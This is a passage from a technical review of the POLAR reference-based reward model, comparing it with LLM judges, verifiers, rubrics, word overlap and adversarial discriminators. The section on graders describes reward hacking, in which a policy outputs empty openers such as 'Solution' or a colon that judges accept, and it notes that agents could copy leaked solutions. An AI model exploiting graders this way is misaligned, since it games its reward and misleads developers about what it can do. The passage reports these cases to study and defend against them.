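where σ is the spread of true quality among responses and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The paper recommends letting K grow in line with ln(pM). A smaller budget wastes labels, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. With p at 1, the limit is 5.0σ for 150,000 comparisons and 5.9σ for 15 million, so a hundred times as many labels adds only 17 per cent.

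This limit assumes that the comparisons are the only information about quality. POLAR also has a reference for each prompt, so it could exceed the limit. That is a good theoretical reason to expect POLAR to withstand more optimisation, but it applies equally to a reward model that uses references without policy discrimination. The paper's experiments use conventional proxies, not POLAR.

Researchers could test POLAR with the same design at modest cost, because the pretrained weights are public and fine-tuning takes little compute. They would use a gold model to rank the fine-tuning triples, then fine-tune POLAR, the version without pretraining and a conventional reward model on those rankings. Best-of-n would give a first result without training any policy. For each prompt, they would increase n from 1 to several thousand and plot the gold score of the chosen response. They would need to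 centre POLAR's scores within each prompt. The gold model's preferences shouldn't match the reference writers', or its scores would reward imitation of their style rather than quality. Human checks near the peak would help to detect this.

### Graders that accept empty or reworded answers

A reference doesn't by itself prevent reward hacking. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied language models that grade a response by comparing it with a reference and answering yes or no. They noticed the hacking when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing only openings such as "Solution", which the grader, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, accepted as correct.

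They then tried ten responses with no content, including a blank space, a colon and "Thought process:", on five sets of reasoning questions. On a set covering many subjects, Llama-3-70B accepted a blank space 76.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o accepted "Thought process:" 28.9 per cent of the time, while Claude 4's worst result was 4.1 per cent. Training a model specifically to check answers didn't reliably help. General-Verifier, a grader trained this way, accepted a blank space on 66.8 per cent of problems in a mathematics set.

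To fix this, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these openings as incorrect and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. Graders trained on the combined data accepted almost none of the ten responses, and the smaller one still agreed closely with human judges on ordinary answers.

Zhao and colleagues didn't test POLAR, which may be harder to hack than these graders because it gives a score instead of a yes or no. A response of just a colon is a useful hack only if it outscores the policy's usual responses. But POLAR's training provides little protection. Hardly any model in the policy pool writes such responses, so the pretraining data barely constrain their scores, and the fine-tuning candidates were ordinary model responses too. Scoring the ten strings with the released weights would take minutes, and truncated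 openings could easily serve as rejected candidates in fine-tuning.

Rewording is a subtler problem. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered the questions and answers in RewardBench in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better. Some changes were natural, such as paraphrases and typing errors, and others were deliberately misleading. In RewardBench, all the correct mathematics answers put the result in a box, and all the wrong ones put it under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut one reward model's accuracy from over 95 per cent to 73 per cent. Changing a few words without changing the meaning reversed the preference of a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, an updated version of one of POLAR's competitors.

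Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. On the harder chat questions, this reduced the average loss of accuracy across all the changes from 16.6 to 8.7 points, but lowered accuracy on the original questions from 70.6 to 66.4 per cent. POLAR's pretraining instead encourages different scores for an answer and its paraphrase, since paraphrasing can remove the clues that identify which model wrote the answer. Fine-tuning on paraphrased candidates might counteract this.

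*reWordBench*, released in March 2025 before POLAR, changes only prompts and responses. A similar test for POLAR should also rewrite the reference while keeping the candidates unchanged. In the strawberry example, a longer reference with the same answer reversed the order of two correct candidates.

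## POLAR compared with other ways to grade against a reference

A developer who has a reference answer for each prompt can compute a reward from it without POLAR. A language model can score the new answer against the reference, a program can count the words the two share, and a discriminator can learn during training to recognise the reference writer's style. Dou and colleagues tested none of these methods in reinforcement learning. Apart from their own controls, they compared POLAR only with conventional reward models that had not been trained to use a reference.

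| Grader | Input for each score | Output | Cost of a score | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR | Prompt, reference, candidate | Number with no fixed zero | One reading by a small model | Marks down good answers in an unexpected form |
| Language-model judge | The same, plus grading instructions | Usually a mark on a fixed scale | One reading, plus writing the verdict | Marks vary between runs, and empty answers can pass |
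| Trained verifier | Question, known answer, candidate | Correct or incorrect | As for a judge, usually with a smaller model | Gives no credit for a partly right answer |
| Rubric | Prompt, candidate, list of criteria | Share of the criteria met | One judge call, or one per criterion | Misses whatever the list leaves out |
| Word overlap | Reference, candidate | Number from 0 to 1 | Almost nothing | Ignores meaning |
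| Discriminator trained alongside the policy | Prompt, candidate | Number whose meaning shifts during training | One reading, plus continual training | Unstable rewards |

POLAR takes little compute mainly because it is small and generates no text. Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens and the reference and candidate have 500 each. At two operations per parameter per token, POLAR-7B needs about 1.7 × 10¹³ operations to produce a score. A 70-billion-parameter judge that processes the same text and generates a 200-token verdict needs nearly 12 times as many. A 7-billion-parameter judge that outputs only a number needs about as many operations as POLAR-7B.

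### Language-model judges

*Long-MDR* (2026) trains agents that answer research questions by searching through text and images. A language model compares the agent's final answer with the known answer and gives a score between 0 and 1. The answers are often lists or descriptions, so a right-or-wrong check would discard a lot of information. With graded scores, an answer that recovers three of five facts can get partial credit.

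The judge's marks vary slightly when it grades the same answer again, and some common training methods magnify this noise. They subtract the average mark for a group of responses and then divide by the group's standard deviation. If four responses get marks of 0.79, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81, and another four get 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, the best response in each group gets the same advantage, 1.41, although the first group's differences may be pure noise. *Long-MDR* therefore skips the division. Comparing each mark with the average of the other three gives the best responses advantages of 0.013 and 0.67.

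POLAR has no such noise, because the same input gives the same score apart from rounding. However, a mark on a fixed scale is easier to combine with other rewards. *Long-MDR* uses

reward = max(0, a + b − p)

where a is the judge's mark, b is a bonus for completing the task and p is a penalty for behaviour such as giving up after very few searches. The reward is zero if the agent makes more than one tool call in any round.

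POLAR's scores don't fit this formula. In the published *Dune* example, every candidate except the exact copy has a negative score, so the others would all get zero unless the bonus were very large. A developer could instead score a fixed baseline response against the same reference, subtract that score from the candidate's, and put the difference through the Bradley-Terry formula. With the humourless summary as the baseline, the *Game of Thrones* joke would get 0.85, which could replace *a*.

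Dou and colleagues object that judges pass on the biases of the language models behind them. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to POLAR's training runs, because language models wrote the references POLAR was matching and so their habits affected the reward. Human rankings may correct some of this bias, but a judge could learn from them too. A judge can also follow written instructions to ignore length or formatting, although it may not do so reliably.

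### Verifiers for questions with known answers

*Intern-S1* (2025), the technical report on a scientific model from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a system that uses both POLAR and a trained verifier. For mathematics, science and visual questions with known answers, the developers gave the policy a binary reward based on fixed rules and CompassVerifier, a small language model trained to check answers. Rules alone reject some correct answers because of how they are written, and the verifier was meant to accept these.

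When every response to a question gets the same binary reward, comparing them gives no information. Intern-S1 generated eight responses per question, and a policy that is right 90 per cent of the time gets all eight right in 43 per cent of cases. The developers discarded groups that were entirely right or entirely wrong. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), on a later model from the same laboratory, describes replacing such groups with new ones.

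POLAR's scores rarely tie, so it would give a training signal for every group. But when all eight answers are correct, that signal mostly reflects form. On the strawberry question, POLAR-7B scored two correct answers more than 7 points apart. Discarding such a group is probably better when the question has one right answer. A graded score is more useful for an essay or a joke, where eight acceptable responses can still differ widely in quality.

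A leaked reference is also less of a problem for a verifier than for POLAR. In the experiments so far, the policy had only the prompt, but an agent working on a computer may find the solution in a file. *Intern-S2-Preview* describes keeping correct code changes and the scoring tests out of the agent's workspace and removing old versions of the code that might contain the fix. POLAR would need similar precautions, because it gives an exact copy of the reference a much higher score than an equally good original answer. A verifier would also accept a copied answer, but it wouldn't score it higher than a correct answer the agent worked out itself.

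### Rubrics and shared words

A rubric replaces the comparison with a list of requirements. A person or a language model reads the reference and lists what makes it good, and a judge then checks each candidate against that list. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) mentions one such method, ROPD, which builds a separate rubric for each prompt.

For the *Dune* prompt, a simple rubric could require a summary to be short, witty, accurate and confined to the first novel. The reference and the *Game of Thrones* joke each meet all four requirements, so they tie, whereas POLAR-7B scores them 7.4 points apart. The four other published candidates each fail one requirement, so an equally weighted rubric gives them all 0.75. POLAR does better here because it ranks the humourless summary above the one that covers several novels. Unequal weights could also separate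 these four, but someone would have to choose them.

A rubric also depends on whoever decides which features of the reference matter. "Contains a joke" is a sensible criterion, while "mentions a beach" would bring back the accidental preferences that a rubric is supposed to remove. But people can read a rubric and delete a bad criterion, whereas POLAR's judgment of which features matter is hidden in its weights.

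Word overlap needs no model at all. One simple version is

score = 2 × shared words / (words in the reference + words in the candidate)

Applying this formula to the candidates published by InternLM, ignoring capitals and punctuation, gives a direct comparison with POLAR-7B on the same texts.

| Candidate summary of *Dune* | Word overlap | POLAR-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the reference | 1.00 | 0.47 |
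| Near-copy with magic and dark wizards | 0.82 | −7.71 |
| Witty but overlong | 0.20 | −8.43 |
| Concise but humourless | 0.10 | −8.65 |
| *Game of Thrones* joke | 0.00 | −6.92 |
| Covers several novels | 0.00 | −10.36 |

The best original summary shares no words with the reference, so it gets the same word-overlap score as the summary POLAR ranks last. The humourless summary scores higher only because it shares "a" and "and" with the reference.

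Overlap does no better on the strawberry question with the longer reference. Two candidates spell out the letters the same way, but one concludes that there are three and the other that there are two. Both get an overlap score of 0.78, because the reference writes the number as a digit and contains neither "three" nor "two". POLAR-7B scores them at −2.01 and −8.47. The correct one-sentence answer has an overlap score of only 0.43, so a policy trained on overlap would learn to spell out the letters but not to count them.

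InternLM chose these examples to illustrate POLAR, and they are hard cases for word matching. Word overlap is a more reasonable measure for translation, where good answers tend to share much of their wording. Still, the examples show that POLAR does something a word count can't, so a good language-model judge is a more serious alternative to POLAR than word overlap is.

### Discriminators that keep learning

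Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD) is the closest of these methods to POLAR, but it trains its discriminator during reinforcement learning instead of beforehand. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye et al., 2025) introduces GAD as a way to transfer abilities from a teacher model to a student when the developer can obtain the teacher's text but not its probabilities, as is usual with commercial models.

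*SODA* (2026) describes the procedure. The student first imitates the teacher's responses for one pass through the data, while the discriminator learns to score the teacher's responses above the student's, using the Bradley-Terry loss. In the adversarial training that follows, the student writes new responses and learns to raise the scores the discriminator gives them, while the discriminator keeps learning to separate the student's latest responses from the teacher's.

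GAD's discriminator scores a candidate without a reference because it has already learned what the teacher's responses look like. It has to be trained on each new teacher's responses, whereas POLAR receives a new reference with every input and can switch teachers from one prompt to the next.

With the Bradley-Terry loss, an ideal discriminator of this kind would give a response y the score

log [teacher's probability of y / student's probability of y]

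plus a constant for each prompt. This is the log-ratio from POLAR's theoretical argument, with the current student in place of the initial policy. A frozen reward model can't follow the changing denominator, but GAD's discriminator can, because it trains on the student's new responses. If it were perfect at every step, a policy-gradient update would move the student in the direction that most quickly reduces KL(student ‖ teacher). GAD therefore comes closer than POLAR to minimising a distance between policies, though a real discriminator only approximates the ratio.

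Continual training also keeps the discriminator from rewarding the same habit indefinitely. For example, if the teacher uses more headings than the student, the discriminator rewards headings only until the student uses them as often as the teacher does.

The drawback is that the reward keeps changing. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* shows that it depends explicitly on which student responses serve as the discriminator's negative examples, and proposes persistent comparisons to make it more stable. Keeping old examples can also distort the reward. In the *Dune* example, suppose half of the negatives come from the starting policy and half from the current one. When the student matches the teacher exactly, the ideal scores for the dull, competent and witty summaries are −0.46, 0.11 and 0.44 instead of zero. The reward would therefore still push the student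 to write witty summaries more often than the teacher does. That may be welcome for wit, but the reward would also push the student to use headings more often than the teacher does.

Ye and colleagues report that GAD, with GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, made Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct comparable to the teacher on prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of chatbot conversations. GAD also consistently beat supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's responses. GPT-4o graded the responses, so the result shares a weakness with POLAR's largest gains. A student trained to imitate one OpenAI model may get higher grades from another for reasons unrelated to quality.

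POLAR also beat supervised fine-tuning on the same references, but GAD has a similar advantage without policy-discrimination pretraining. This fits the evidence from POLAR's own controls that much of POLAR's advantage comes from using reinforcement learning itself.

Continually training the discriminator takes more compute per candidate but avoids the large initial pretraining run. With the text lengths used above and a discriminator the size of POLAR-7B, scoring each candidate, then training on it and one teacher response, takes about four times as many operations as a POLAR score. But POLAR-7B's pretraining took as many operations as the extra training would take over more than 2,000 runs of 1.25 million candidates each. Pretraining from scratch is therefore hard to justify by compute savings alone, but a developer who downloads the released weights needs compute only for scoring.

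### Head-to-head results

A few searches found no paper from outside POLAR's team that compares it with any of these graders in reinforcement learning, but one may exist. The performance figures for GAD and POLAR come from different student models, prompts and tests, so they can't show which method is better.

The most useful experiment would repeat POLAR's InternLM3 run with the same prompts and references and replace only the grader. Using a 7-billion-parameter judge that gives a score would test whether POLAR uses the reference better than a language model of the same size. Using a larger judge would show how much spending more on grading improves quality. GAD could use the same text, but its discriminator would learn the average style of the four models that wrote the references. People should grade some of the final responses, because any of these methods could teach a style that automated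 graders score highly.

### POLAR in Intern-S1 and later models

The clearest evidence of POLAR's practical use is Intern-S1, whose technical report came out in August 2025. Its developers used POLAR-7B as the "primary reward function" for open-ended conversations, which were one part of a reinforcement-learning stage covering more than 1,000 tasks. They assembled the prompts and references automatically, much as in POLAR's own experiments.

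Intern-S1 reasons at length before it answers, and the developers sent POLAR only the text after the reasoning. This avoids comparing a long chain of thought with a finished answer. It also partly solves the problem with the strawberry question, where a short reference could discourage the policy from spelling out the letters. The policy can count them in its reasoning and still give a short answer that resembles the reference.

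The training method differed from the PPO used in the POLAR experiments. Responses with a positive advantage became examples to imitate, while the others received a negative signal. A very high score therefore doesn't strengthen the imitation signal, which limits the bonus for copying, but it can still harm other responses by raising the average. Suppose seven of eight responses score −6.92, like the *Game of Thrones* joke, and the eighth scores 0.47 because it happens to copy the reference. If the advantage is measured from the average, as is common, all seven good jokes receive the negative signal because they fall below the average of −6.0. Such a copy is quite possible when the answer is short, though unlikely when it is long.

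*Intern-S1* doesn't isolate POLAR's contribution. The experiments in its reinforcement-learning section test how to select training questions and how to stop the policy from losing variety, but none replaces POLAR with another reward model for open-ended prompts. Intern-S1's developers evidently thought POLAR practical for a large model, but the finished model's benchmark scores can't show that it was the best choice.

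It is less clear whether the laboratory kept using POLAR. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes a successor to Intern-S1 with a trillion parameters, four times as many. It explains how the developers kept reinforcement learning stable at that scale but doesn't name a reward model or cite POLAR. The developers may have reused the earlier reward system without describing it again.

*Intern-S2-Preview*, from August 2026, points more clearly towards other graders. Its account of reinforcement learning covers "verifiable objectives", with rewards from verifiers for reasoning and from tests for agents, and doesn't mention POLAR. General conversation appears in the supervised fine-tuning data. This doesn't prove that the developers abandoned POLAR, but open-ended preference training is less prominent than in *Intern-S1*.

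The newer model also shows when POLAR isn't needed. Its developers trained one expert for reasoning and another for agent tasks, then merged them through on-policy distillation, in which a student learns from a teacher on text the student writes. Because they owned both experts, they could compute the probability each gives to any token and compare the student with the target policy directly, instead of estimating closeness from two samples. POLAR is useful when the target is known only through text, as with human writing or another company's model.

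### Released models and outside use

InternLM has made POLAR fairly easy to try. Both sizes run on LMDeploy, SGLang and vLLM, three common programs for serving language models. The trainer sends the prompt, reference and candidate to a separate POLAR server and gets a score back, so the reward model doesn't have to share GPUs with the policy. The SGLang instructions cover only versions 0.4.3.post4 to 0.4.4.post1, which could be inconvenient for a developer with a newer installation.

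In September 2025, InternLM added support for training with VERL, an open-source reinforcement-learning library. InternLM's repository includes a script that trains a Qwen2.5 model on HH-RLHF prompts. The reference goes into a field called "ground_truth", even when it is only one of many acceptable answers. The connecting code is evidence that POLAR works with VERL, but because it is in InternLM's repository, it isn't evidence that VERL's developers or users have adopted POLAR.

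POLAR shows little public sign of use outside the laboratory. A copy of the *POLAR-7B* model card saved in June 2026 showed 41 downloads in the previous month, and no hosting company on the site offered the model as a service. An earlier copy of InternLM's collection page showed 98. These counts miss downloads from ModelScope, a Chinese site that also distributes the weights, and a laboratory that downloads a model once can use it for months. Still, they suggest that few developers were starting to try POLAR a year after its release. A search found no report from another developer that names POLAR as a source of rewards, though a fuller search might.
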